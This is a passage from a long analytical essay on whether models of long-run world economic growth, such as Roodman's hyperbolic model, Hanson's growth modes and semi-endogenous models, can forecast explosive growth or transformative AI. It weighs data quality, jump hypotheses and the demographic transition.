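| 3% a year | 23 years | 5,500 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 620 years |
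| 100% a year | 1 year | 234 years |
| 100% a month | 1 month | just under 20 years |

Karnofsky also cites a similar calculation for energy, which gives an earlier limit. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the entire output of the sun within 1,400 years. Growth at that rate multiplies energy use by ten every century. The galaxy has roughly a hundred billion (10¹¹) stars, so people would need the output of all of them after another 1,100 years.

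Some readers objected that an economy can grow without using more material, because people might keep inventing things they value more highly out of the same atoms. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepts that this is possible and works out what it would take. He supposes, very generously, that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a whole year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would be worth more than all of this in about 9,150 years.

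Karnofsky overstates the number of seconds in a year by a factor of ten, but correcting this brings the date forward only to about 9,000 years from now. Even enormous changes in the assumptions move the date little, because an economy growing at 2% a year grows tenfold about every 116 years. After a further 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better than a perfect year. Karnofsky doesn't claim to have proved this impossible, but he asks why anyone would expect a trend that is two centuries old to last another hundred centuries.

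If growth can't continue at its present rate, it can slow down and stop, it can accelerate until it meets some physical limit, or a catastrophe can end it. Karnofsky doesn't consider a gradual slowdown the most likely, because the long-run chart shows growth accelerating.

Karnofsky's arithmetic seems sound, but it is weak evidence about this century. Growth could continue at 2% a year for 82 centuries before reaching his limit. If the change were equally likely to come in any of them, the chance of its coming in this one would be about 1.2%, and even then it might be a slowdown. Some readers objected, in effect, that a limit thousands of years away doesn't matter now. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky replies that actions today might matter for billions of years. He adds that people who see how unusual the present is may be more open to strange futures, and so better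 at noticing the ones that might really happen. That is a reason to keep an open mind, but to argue for an explosion this century, he has to return to the long-run acceleration of growth.

### The mechanism behind the acceleration

Roodman's equation for long-run growth is a special case of models that economists already use. He thinks this makes it less open to the criticism of mere curve-fitting, which would apply if nobody could explain the acceleration. He compares it with a forecast of coronavirus cases by a research group called IHME, which fitted the hump shape of the outbreaks in Wuhan and Italy to American data without representing how the virus passes from one person to another.

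The economist Robert Solow built the best known of these models in the 1950s. In it, people invest part of what they produce in capital, but the workforce and technology grow at constant rates that the economist chooses in advance. As a result, the economy's growth also settles at a constant rate. In Roodman's version, output feeds into population and technology in the same way as it feeds into capital. Steady growth then almost never occurs, and the economy tends either to accelerate or to decay.

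Two of Roodman's simulations show how unstable such an economy can be. Population starts at 1 in both, but the other inputs start at 0.03117 in one run and 0.03107 in the other. With the higher value, which Roodman chose to produce a takeoff around 1800, the economy barely changes for a long time and then takes off at about that date. With the lower value, it never escapes poverty.

This instability can persist even if ideas get harder to find, as research on American productivity suggests they do. In Roodman's equations, the technology gained from a given amount of research spending is proportional to *A*^φ, where *A* is the existing level of technology. If φ is −1, doubling the level of technology halves what the same spending achieves. With his illustrative values for the other constants, an economy with constant output is unstable as long as φ is above −9. Stability would be possible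 only if each doubling of technology cut the yield of research by a factor of at least about 500. Roodman's estimate of φ from American data for 1930–2015 is about −3, which means a cut by a factor of eight. This result is only about whether output can stay constant, and it does not show how fast growth would accelerate.

Roodman concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person stayed roughly constant. This is evidence against the view of some economists that steady population growth explains steady economic growth. He therefore finds it hard to rule out that the steady period is temporary.

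All of this relies on Kremer's loop, in which more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. Davidson notes that labour, capital and technology could all accumulate in this way over the last 10,000 years. But higher output no longer leads to more people, because richer people have fewer children. In the comment Karnofsky quotes, Roodman says this could hold back the predicted acceleration to the extent that people don't replace workers with robots.

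AI might restore the link, because if AI systems could do people's work, a richer economy could build more computers and run more AI systems, which could produce more ideas without population growth. According to *A note on historical economic growth*, most growth models imply explosive growth once machines do all the work of both research and production. Karnofsky thinks automating research alone would be enough. His theoretical case would stand even if the historical data did not fit, though he would consider it less solid.

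If the argument from the mechanism is sound, it supports the conditional forecast that growth would accelerate sharply if AI could replace human workers and researchers. The GWP series contains no information about when AI will be able to do this. Roodman's curve reaches 30% growth in the 2040s only if the loop keeps working until then. If the loop has stopped and only AI can restart it, the date depends on progress in AI, and the growth record no longer provides a forecast independent of that progress.

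### From growth dates to AI dates

Growth in GWP is also close to what people want to forecast. Forecasts from benchmarks or compute need a further step from the model to its effects on the world, but a forecast of 30% growth does not, because growth at that rate would itself be a transformation. This makes the growth forecast relevant, though its date may still be wrong.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose recent AI timelines rely on trends in AI itself, worked out what Roodman's model implies about AI. He used Cotra's definition of transformative AI, a tenfold speed-up of world growth, which would more than double the world economy within four years of the AI's arrival. Kokotajlo measured Roodman's chart with a ruler and found that the world economy doubles between about 2037 and 2040 on the median path. That puts transformative AI at about 2037, six years before the model's date for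 30% growth. The date is earlier partly because the AI has to exist at the start of the doubling, and partly because an economy can double in four years while growing by only 19% a year.

The conversion is rough. On the smooth version of Roodman's curve, the first doubling to take only four years begins in 2034. Kokotajlo, measuring with a ruler, found a doubling that takes about three years.

Kokotajlo also estimated the chance of earlier dates. In about 10% of Roodman's simulated futures, GWP is close to infinite by 2037, and in about 20% it is by 2040. Kokotajlo set these dates ten years earlier, which gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2027 and 20% by 2030. He said this step was perhaps too hasty.

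Kokotajlo advised against using any of these dates. He thought Cotra's method was better because it uses more relevant information, and he valued the growth model mainly for answering the claim that transformative AI would be unprecedented or contrary to historical trends. He also said the model had been overconfident in the past. GWP grew faster than it predicted before 1970 and more slowly afterwards, so in recent decades the date at which it predicts infinite GWP has kept getting later. He suggested that anyone who wanted to use the model should move the median well beyond 2037 and widen the range a great deal.

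He also objected to using GWP at all. In his view, planning should focus on the point of no return, after which it is too late to change how AI turns out. He thought this could well come several years before growth accelerates, though it could also come several years after. In that case GWP would also be a proxy, and for some purposes a late one. Roodman, too, calls GWP only a rough proxy for the scale of human activity.

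### Giving the growth model a small weight

Someone who distrusts the model can still think it deserves some weight. Roodman consults an outside view partly on the Bayesian grounds that a probability estimate is most accurate when it incorporates all available information. He doesn't insist on combining the views by formula, but a formula shows how much even a small weight on the model can change the overall estimate.

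Suppose a standard projection gives a 0.1% chance of 30% growth by 2043, and Roodman's model gives 50%. A forecaster who puts 95% of the weight on the standard projection and 5% on Roodman's model gets

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 2.6%

The forecaster's median growth forecast hardly changes, but her probability of explosive growth rises 26-fold. Almost all of that probability comes from the model she mostly disbelieves. This happens whenever one model gives extreme outcomes a substantial probability (a fat tail) and the other gives them almost none.

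Randomness tends to make the upper tail of Roodman's model even fatter. In his alternative histories, an epidemic might delay the wheel by a thousand years, or a lucky invention might come early. Because a larger economy grows faster, an early invention would also bring every later advance forward, so good luck compounds more strongly than it would under steady growth.

The argument produces a probability, which is more than the modest use needs, but that probability depends on the weight. A weight of 5% means a 5% chance that the equation still describes the world economy, and forecasters can't estimate that chance from the GWP series. A forecaster who put it at 20% would get a probability of about 10%, and one who was sure that the demographic transition had ended the old pattern would be back at 0.1%.

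## Whether growth accelerated steadily or jumped once or twice

Roodman's curve gives a date for explosive growth because it treats twelve thousand years of output as one accelerating process. History might instead consist of long periods of slow growth separated by one or two abrupt changes. A forecaster who believes this can project the current growth rate of a few percent a year forward, but can't use that trend to predict when the next change will come.

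Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tested the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, his name for the claim that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little evidence for it. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he sees almost no sign that this continued an older trend. He thinks a single transition around that time fits the evidence at least as well.

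### Where the premodern figures come from

As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades before Kremer's paper.

For later centuries, economists usually rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) concludes that the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. For example, the atlas gives Burma's population back to 400 BCE, but the only records it cites are a 1783 house count and colonial censuses that began in 1871. For 35% of countries, McEvedy and Jones entered the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. Other databases are not an independent check, because the economist Angus Maddison, whose estimates of historical output are widely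 used, drew extensively on the atlas for the years before 1500.

McEvedy and Jones also defended their world total for AD 1 by saying that it fitted an exponential growth curve. Guinnane thinks they wanted their figures to show population growing at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute, because steady growth in these numbers may only reflect the compilers' assumption, and acceleration in them may not reflect history either. Roodman's output series has the same weakness, because its early figures depend mostly on population estimates.

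### How one wrong figure can reverse the trend

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended continuous acceleration in a comment on Garfinkel's post. But he agreed that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 would change the result, and that the real error could easily be larger.

Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 180 million in AD 1 and 450 million in 1500. Roodman uses the first figure, and the other two are round numbers for illustration. The table shows how growth before and after AD 1 changes if the AD 1 figure is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

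| Population in AD 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE to AD 1 | Annual growth, AD 1 to 1500 | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 million | 0.034% | 0.088% | 2.6 |
| 180 million | 0.038% | 0.061% | 1.6 |
| 270 million | 0.042% | 0.034% | 0.8 |

If the population in AD 1 was 180 million, growth sped up by about 60% after that date, but if it was 270 million, growth slowed down. A figure 35% higher than 180 million would make the two rates equal. An error in the AD 1 population changes the later growth rate almost seven times as much as the earlier one, because it is spread over 1,500 years instead of 10,000.

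Christiano does a similar calculation. If population grew fivefold from AD 1 to 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BCE, it would have grown about 13,000-fold before AD 1, from about 14,000 people to 180 million. Christiano doesn't think the early figures could be that far off, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, a constant rate implies about 100-fold growth before AD 1, which he finds much more plausible. He provisionally accepts that this period provides little evidence about whether growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution.

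### Evidence from archaeology and history

Garfinkel looked for better data in archaeology. Archaeologists can estimate population changes from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. These estimates often show a region's population surging within a particular millennium, which archaeologists usually attribute to the start of intensive farming there. Garfinkel considers the best-founded datasets at least weakly in tension with steady acceleration, but he gives about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are no help in settling the question.

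Christiano trusts the archaeological evidence less because when people change how they live, they leave different things behind, so the number of remains can change even if the population doesn't. He also tried fitting curves to models of continuous growth with random shocks, and single runs of those models looked to him much like the archaeological series. A surge in one region is therefore weak evidence of a jump.

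Garfinkel also estimated the acceleration exponent *B* from world population figures up to 1700. His confidence interval, about −0.2 to 0.5, includes both zero, which would mean exponential growth, and values that would mean strong acceleration. It excludes Kremer's value of one and, narrowly, Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for output over the whole period. Garfinkel gives this result little weight because the data are so poor and he used a simple model of random error.

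Garfinkel's doubts come largely from reading economic history. Farming societies grew by clearing land, spreading crops and livestock, and accumulating draft animals. Modern economies have fossil fuels, organised research and financial institutions that hardly existed before. In Kremer's model, growth was faster in 1950 than in 10,000 BC mainly because more people were having ideas, an explanation Garfinkel finds insufficient. His deliberately unfair example is a world with as many hunter-gatherers as there are people today, which a version of the theory predicts would soon be growing much faster than the modern economy. Roodman replies that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that larger populations try out more of these too.

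Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account of how several changes could have triggered one another. Expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and England had cheap coal to power them. Work in trade and manufacturing also spread literacy and numeracy. Eventually this supported organised research, and growth could continue without further expansion of trade.

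Christiano objects that growth had already accelerated a lot before this tipping point, and that forecasters most need to predict that earlier acceleration. He adds that having many causes makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel thinks they did change within the same few centuries, though he admits that historians' explanations of why are never quite satisfying.

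### What counts as a good fit

Roodman commented on the post that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of *B*. A growth rate proportional to the size of the economy means *B* = 1, but any value above zero produces a singularity. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so evidence against *B* = 1 counts against Kremer's version of the hypothesis but not Roodman's. Garfinkel accepted this. He had focused on *B* = 1 when reading the radiocarbon graphs because it differs enough from exponential growth to support at least a tentative judgement.

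Roodman also objects to claiming that a curve fits history without specifying what kind of error would count against it. If output equals a curve plus an error, and the error can be anything, then every curve fits. A testable model needs a rule for the errors, usually that they are random and independent. For example, if a fitted curve levels off in 1950 but population keeps rising, every later error has the same sign, which is evidence that the curve has the wrong shape.

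Kremer checked his errors for problems of this kind. Garfinkel conceded that he had never stated what would count as confirmation. As a standard, he proposed that the estimate of *B* should not be significantly below 0.5, given accurate data from 5000 BC to 1700 and a plausible model of random shocks.

Christiano takes the alternative to continuous acceleration to be three periods of exponential growth, for foragers, farmers and industry. A sum of three exponential curves has six constants, a size and a growth rate for each, while a simple hyperbola has three. He argues that the extra constants should make the sum fit much better, so a slightly better fit would not favour it. He also judges that it fits the data after 1500 terribly, and those are the most reliable data available. Growth kept speeding up over these centuries, as continuous acceleration predicts.

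Garfinkel replies that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like one exponential curve overtaking another, particularly across the whole world. The figures for 1500 to 1800 are also partly guesswork. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas may have raised population during this period, and that increase would be weak evidence about the underlying trend.

Garfinkel's reply makes the jump hypothesis harder to test. If the transition can take any shape over several centuries, the data after 1500 can't count strongly for or against it. He considers the two accounts "at least comparably plausible" and does not claim that the data establish a jump.

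### Roodman's test of his own model

Roodman tested whether the industrial revolution could be an ordinary fluctuation around his curve. He fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. He repeated this for other dates between 1600 and 2019, each time using only earlier data.

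Output was above the 90th percentile again in 1870 and 1913, even though Roodman had refitted the model each time to include the fast growth before that date. If the model were right, the 14 results would be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the chance of three or more in a row above the 90th percentile would be only about 1%. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that his model is not flexible enough for events as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. The four results since 1990 are low, which means recent growth has been slower than the model predicts.

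This is better evidence for a jump than the ancient population figures, because it comes from centuries with better data and from a model that explicitly accounts for error. But it does not show that a jump model would do better, because Roodman did not test one in the same way. In his comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman calls it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are in the past.

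### Newer estimates of when growth began

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates productivity in England during the transition using wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the period. The Black Death and later plagues halved the population. Wages rose because workers were scarce, then fell as the population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not improved. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

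"When Did Growth Begin?" (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson) finds no productivity growth in England before 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. This looks more like a transition lasting at least two centuries than a single jump around 1800. It also fits Garfinkel's version of the jump hypothesis better than one in which the jump starts with the steam engine.

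The estimate of zero growth in England before 1600 is weaker evidence against Kremer than it looks, because his model implies very slow growth that early. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the rate implied by his population data for 1200 to 1500 is within their range of uncertainty. Their estimate also covers only England, while the hyperbolic hypothesis is about the whole world.

Steady growth may not be exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. For the distant past, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) suggests that productivity followed a series of straight lines, with a different yearly gain on each. Growth would then have jumped at the start of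 each new line, and percentage growth would have slowed after each jump. Productivity is only one part of GWP, so this does not by itself show how total output grew.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson had already used jumps to make a forecast. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he modelled two million years of world output as a series of "modes", each with its own constant growth rate.

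In the simplest version, the economy is a sum of exponential curves. A fast-growing part can exist for a long time without affecting the total because it starts tiny. Once it overtakes the older part, the whole economy grows at the faster rate, so growth appears to jump even though each part grows steadily. This version needs four curves, and one of them, which doubles every 58 years, seems only to smooth the change from farming to industry.

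Hanson prefers a version with three modes and an extra constant, *a*, for each transition. It combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, this is an ordinary sum. When *a* is very large, the change to the larger mode is immediate, and when *a* is close to zero, it is very gradual. The fitted values are 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farming having competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry.

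| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Doublings of output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The three-mode version has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But it has eight constants to the hyperbola's three, so Christiano's objection applies here too.

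To forecast how fast the next mode will grow, Hanson assumes that it will outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes outpaced the ones before them. Farming doubled about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry doubles about 144 times as fast as farming. Hanson also compares hunting with the earlier growth of the largest animal brains, which gives a factor of about 152. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

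These results look precise partly because Hanson counts three modes. His four-curve version gives the next mode a doubling time of about 0.05 to 4 years. At the slow end, growth would not count as explosive. In the final version of the paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

The date of the next growth mode is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many doublings as the growth of brains did, the next mode will arrive in 2072. Another way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

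Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-curve version predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth, because it had industry becoming dominant in about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that forecasts of timing are less reliable than forecasts of growth rates. But the preferred version's forecast of growth rates has also been poor since then. It implied that the economy's doubling time would fall from about 15 years towards 6.3, but output took about 19 years to double after 2000.

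A new growth mode might give little warning. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value, for example from 3% to about 3.2%. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. Hanson suggests that computers that replace most human labour could cause such a change.

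Roodman mainly objects that no theory explains the modes. Taken literally, the sum of curves implies that the beginnings of industry already existed two million years ago and took a long time to become visible. Hanson mentions a more plausible explanation, in which a new mode becomes possible only once the economy is large or advanced enough. A larger economy might also have more chances to discover one. In that case growth would depend on the size of the economy, as it does in Roodman's model, but speed up in steps.

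### Whether jumps make another transformation less likely

If growth has jumped twice, as the jump hypothesis holds, Garfinkel thinks the chance of at least one more jump should come out above 50%, depending on one's starting assumptions. This is lower than the near-certainty that Roodman's model implies, but Garfinkel says it "certainly won't be low". His estimate covers a jump at any time in the future, so it doesn't give the chance of one this century.

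The chance of another jump in a given century depends mostly on whether one measures the time between jumps in centuries or in doublings of output. Hanson's record has two jumps in about 20,000 centuries, or 0.01% per century. It also has two jumps in about 26 doublings, or about 8% per doubling. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles about 4.3 times in a century, which makes the chance of another jump about 30%.

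Christiano prefers to measure time in doublings of the economy, because he thinks the wait for the next acceleration depends on how fast the economy is growing. Garfinkel's regressions give more weight to calendar time. Two jumps are too few to show which approach is right, and both assume that whatever caused the earlier jumps can happen again.

Garfinkel suspects that extending a hyperbola usually gives poor predictions, even though it is often the simplest curve that fits a quantity that has recently started to grow much faster. He thinks such a quantity has more often changed from one phase to another. If the modern economy has done so, its present phase could last for a long time.

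A series of jumps can also lead to a singularity. Roodman points out that if each mode is much faster than the last and lasts a similar number of doublings, it will be much shorter than the last. Nine doublings of two weeks each would take about four months. If the next mode were another 150 times faster, it would double roughly every two hours and last less than a day. Hanson doubts that such a sequence could go far before it met physical limits, which he expects the economy to reach within a few decades of the next jump.

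The jump hypothesis therefore removes the reason to expect an explosion around 2047, the median date in Roodman's model, but it does not make another transformation improbable. Christiano thinks growth history supports only "maybe, maybe not". He considers this an important correction to the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past, but he looks at what is happening in technology for anything more definite.

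## Whether the growth model still applies now that population no longer follows output

Growth in the richest economies has not accelerated since 1900, whether it accelerated smoothly or in jumps before then. Economists call these countries the frontier because they already use the most advanced technology and can't grow by copying it from elsewhere. Their output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and Davidson thinks recent data suggest a slowdown, if anything. On a logarithmic scale, US output per person follows an almost straight line, and the Great Depression is the only real exception. The trend is less regular in England and Western Europe.

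Growth in total world output kept rising until about 1960, when it reached about 5% a year, while population was growing fast and poorer countries were catching up. It has since fallen. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025 (The Korea Times, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). It forecasts 2.3% for the United States in both years (Khaleej Times, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026).

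These rates are far below those of Roodman's model, which has predicted too much growth since 1990. The smooth version of his curve, which reaches infinity in 2047, requires growth of about 9% in 2026. That comparison is a little unfair because it assumes output has followed the curve since 2019. If the world economy is instead a fifth larger than in 2019, the equation gives growth of about 7.4%, still more than twice the IMF's figure. Seven years of ordinary growth would then have delayed the predicted date of infinity by about four years, to 2051.

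### How growth can stay steady

Most long-run projections simply assume that technology improves at a constant rate. A semi-endogenous growth model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, offers a reason. In this model, research produces growth but ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs a growing number of researchers. Technology *A* grows at the rate

*g* = *δ*·*L*^*λ*·*A*^(−*β*)

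where *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below one if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth that the same researchers produce.

Suppose the number of researchers grows at a constant rate *n*. The extra researchers push *g* up by a proportion *λn* each year, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas pushes it down by a proportion *βg*. When *g* is small, the first effect is larger and growth speeds up. When *g* is large, growth slows down. The two effects balance when

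*g* = *λn*/*β*

so technology settles at that rate whatever its starting point.

Davidson cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on about 80 years of American data, that corresponds to a *β* of 3.1. If *λ* is 1, each 1% of growth in technology then requires 3.1% growth in the number of researchers. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population while the share of people working in research rises, but that share can't rise forever.

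The model therefore does not imply that 2% growth will continue. If the number of researchers stopped growing while technology was improving at 2% a year, the rate of improvement would fall to 1% after 16 years and to about 0.5% after 48. The United Nations projects that population growth will slow considerably this century, so semi-endogenous models predict slower growth in income per person. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible for this reason. He thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains recent steady growth.

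He prefers this explanation partly because many other models produce steady growth only if some constant has exactly the right value. In the equation above, if the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate is constant only when *β* is exactly zero. It falls toward zero if *β* is slightly higher and rises toward infinity if *β* is slightly lower. Nothing in the model explains why *β* should be zero.

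The economist Pietro Peretto proposed a way around this problem in 2020. In his model, research would accelerate growth, but new firms keep entering the market and spreading research spending more thinly, which holds growth steady. Davidson takes the idea seriously but finds some of its implications implausible. The model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, although many markets have become more concentrated. It also implies that output would reach infinity in a finite time if a government banned new firms.

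### How population made growth accelerate

The semi-endogenous equation can also produce acceleration if better technology leads to more researchers. Suppose *L* is proportional to *A*^*k*, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports *k*% more people, and a fixed share of them do research. Substituting this into the equation gives

*g* = constant × *A*^(*λk* − *β*)

Each advance in technology makes further ideas harder to find, an effect measured by *β*, but it also adds people to look for them, an effect measured by *λk*. Growth accelerates if *λk* is greater than *β*. The difference, *λk* − *β*, is the acceleration exponent, *B*, for technology.

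The table applies this to an economy where technology starts by growing at 2% a year, with *λ* = 1 and *β* = 3.1.

| Number of researchers | Growth of technology after 25 years |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.8% |
| Grows by 6.2% a year | 2.0% |
| Proportional to *A*² | 1.3% |
| Proportional to *A*⁴ | 3.6%, and still accelerating |

The value of *k* depends on how much the fixed supply of land limits output. In Kremer's model, output is *A*·*N*^α, so at subsistence *k* is 1/(1 − α). At Bloom's estimate of *β*, growth accelerates if α is 0.75, which makes *k* 4, but not if α is 0.5, which makes *k* 2. That estimate comes from twentieth-century America, so it may also be a poor guide to invention in farming societies.

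The link between output and population broke in the leading economies around 1880. Incomes rose, but people had fewer children, a change called the demographic transition. Greater output then made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. The number of researchers still grew, but greater output no longer made it grow faster. The same equation can therefore describe both the earlier acceleration and the steady growth that followed.

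Some models include the change explicitly. In a 2001 model by Jones, families have fewer children once they are rich enough. In a model by the economists Oded Galor and David Weil, they do so once technology is improving fast enough. In both models, growth accelerates and then becomes roughly steady. Because their designers wanted to explain these long-run patterns, the good fit is only modest evidence for the models, and Davidson warns against trusting such complicated models too much.

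Ideas also got harder to find, but Davidson concluded that this probably didn't end the acceleration. Various growth models suggest that if population had kept responding to output, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century despite the measured difficulty of finding ideas. They also suggest that the demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had been much easier to find.

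In a semi-endogenous model, a growing population may be only enough to keep economic growth steady. Faster growth would require the number of researchers to grow at an increasing rate. This is a possible reply to the objection that growth should have sped up since 1880 because world population is now several times larger.

The equation Roodman fitted to world output has no variable for population, so a fall in births can't directly contradict it. But the fuller model behind that equation assumes that output raises population. Growth in that model can accelerate even if population stays fixed, though Davidson points out that this requires more extreme constants, which are hard to reconcile with the steady growth of the last hundred years.

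### The break of 1960

Scott Alexander, on his blog Slate Star Codex, dates the end of the acceleration to around 1960. He charted how long the world economy took to double at different times in history. The doubling times fell along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but then they stopped falling. He says an economist in ancient Egypt or Victorian England who extended the line would have predicted infinite output at the same time, give or take a century or two.

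Alexander attributes the break to population, which left its own hyperbolic path at about the same time. Industrial economies built machines to do more of the work, but tractors can't invent things, and an economy could keep adding them without adding researchers as fast as acceleration required.

How sharp the break looks in Alexander's chart depends partly on the axes. He measured time in years before 2020, which spreads out the most recent decades. Measuring back from 2050 or 2100 brings the last few points closer together, so a straight line passes near them. Paul Christiano made a version that plots doubling time against output and so needs no reference date. It shows the same pattern, which suggests that the axes did not create the break.

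The 1960 date also applies only to the world as a whole. In the countries producing most of the new technology, growth stopped accelerating around 1900, but rapid population growth and catch-up in poorer countries kept raising the world growth rate for another sixty years. A forecaster who relied on world output in 1950 would have missed the earlier change in the leading countries.

Roodman suggests that the slower growth since then may be "merely a century-scale pause", like the earlier slowdowns that ended in bursts of innovation. Davidson also thinks 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out another acceleration, especially for someone who trusts none of the models.

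This is a good reply to anyone who treats 2% growth as a law of nature. But earlier slowdowns are weak precedents for the present one, because more output still led to more people then, so growth could accelerate again without any new link between output and research. Since the demographic transition, something has to restore that link. Besides AI, Davidson mentions artificial wombs, genetic engineering and a change in behaviour that leads people to have as many children as they can.

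Growth since 1960 might also have been faster than the statistics show. Statisticians measure real growth by removing the effect of price changes, which is difficult for new products such as smartphones because they have no earlier price to compare. Davidson doubts that correcting for this would make recent growth fit the model. Estimates of growth in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries have the same problem, so correcting all of them might not make recent growth look faster by comparison. Economists' estimates of what people would pay for free services such as email have also been too small to make much difference.

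### Starting from today's growth rate

If the slowdown is a pause that ends soon, growth will rise from its present rate, not from the 7% that Roodman's model predicted for 2020. Davidson therefore adjusted the model to start from the observed rate.

He tried two rough methods. One multiplies the model's growth rate by the same fraction at every step, using 2/7 to turn 7% into 2%. The other starts with the observed rate and lets it rise as the long-run record suggests. With a starting rate of 2%, about the recent growth rate of frontier economies, the first method moves the median date for 30% growth from 2043 to about 2110, and the second gives dates between 2120 and 2140. With a starting rate of 3.5%, the average for world output over the previous twenty years, the date is about 2075.

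The formula for growth on the smooth curve shows why a lower starting rate causes such a long delay. If *g* = 1/(*B*·(*T* − *t*)), the time left before output reaches infinity is

*T* − *t* = 1/(*B*·*g*)

so halving the present growth rate doubles the time left. The table uses *B* = 0.55 and starts in 2020. Its last column gives the medians from the model with random shocks.

| Growth in 2020 | Years until infinity | Smooth curve reaches 30% | Median date for 30% growth with random shocks |
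|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 27 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 53 | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 92 | 2105 | about 2110 or later |

The growth rate has to double about 1.8 times to rise from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to reach 24%. Starting the model at 7% means assuming that the first half of these doublings has already happened. That half is also the slower one, taking about 65 years on the smooth curve, compared with 18 years for the second half.

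The choice of starting rate therefore matters more than most other details. A rate of 3.5% seems to fit the model better, because the model describes total world output. But some of that growth is temporary catch-up, which favors a lower rate. If the curve starts from the IMF's 3.1% for 2026, growth reaches 30% a year around 2079.

Davidson does not claim that his adjustments make the model better, and they may go too far if recent growth has been unusually slow. But he gives the adjusted versions more weight than the original when forecasting from past growth alone. He also fitted the original model to shorter histories, starting at dates from 10,000 BCE to 1800. Every version eventually predicted explosive growth, but those with later starting dates predicted it would come later, because the recent slowdown made up more of their data. The predicted chance of explosive growth by 2100 was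 above 50% when the data began in 1300 or earlier.

These tests still assume that a larger economy tends to grow faster. Correcting the starting rate doesn't restore the link between output and population, so even the forecast of 2110 depends on that link holding.

### Why the model cannot date advanced AI

AI could restore the link between output and the number of researchers if companies could use output to build more AI systems that do research. As Alexander puts it, societies used to turn money into researchers by feeding a larger population, and AI might let them do it by buying computing power.

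The strong use of the growth record treats Roodman's forecast of 30% growth as a forecast of transformative AI too. Davidson rejects this because Roodman's equation applies only while more output leads to more people, or to something that does their work. Advanced AI would have to exist before that was true again, so a forecaster has to use other evidence to estimate when it will arrive.

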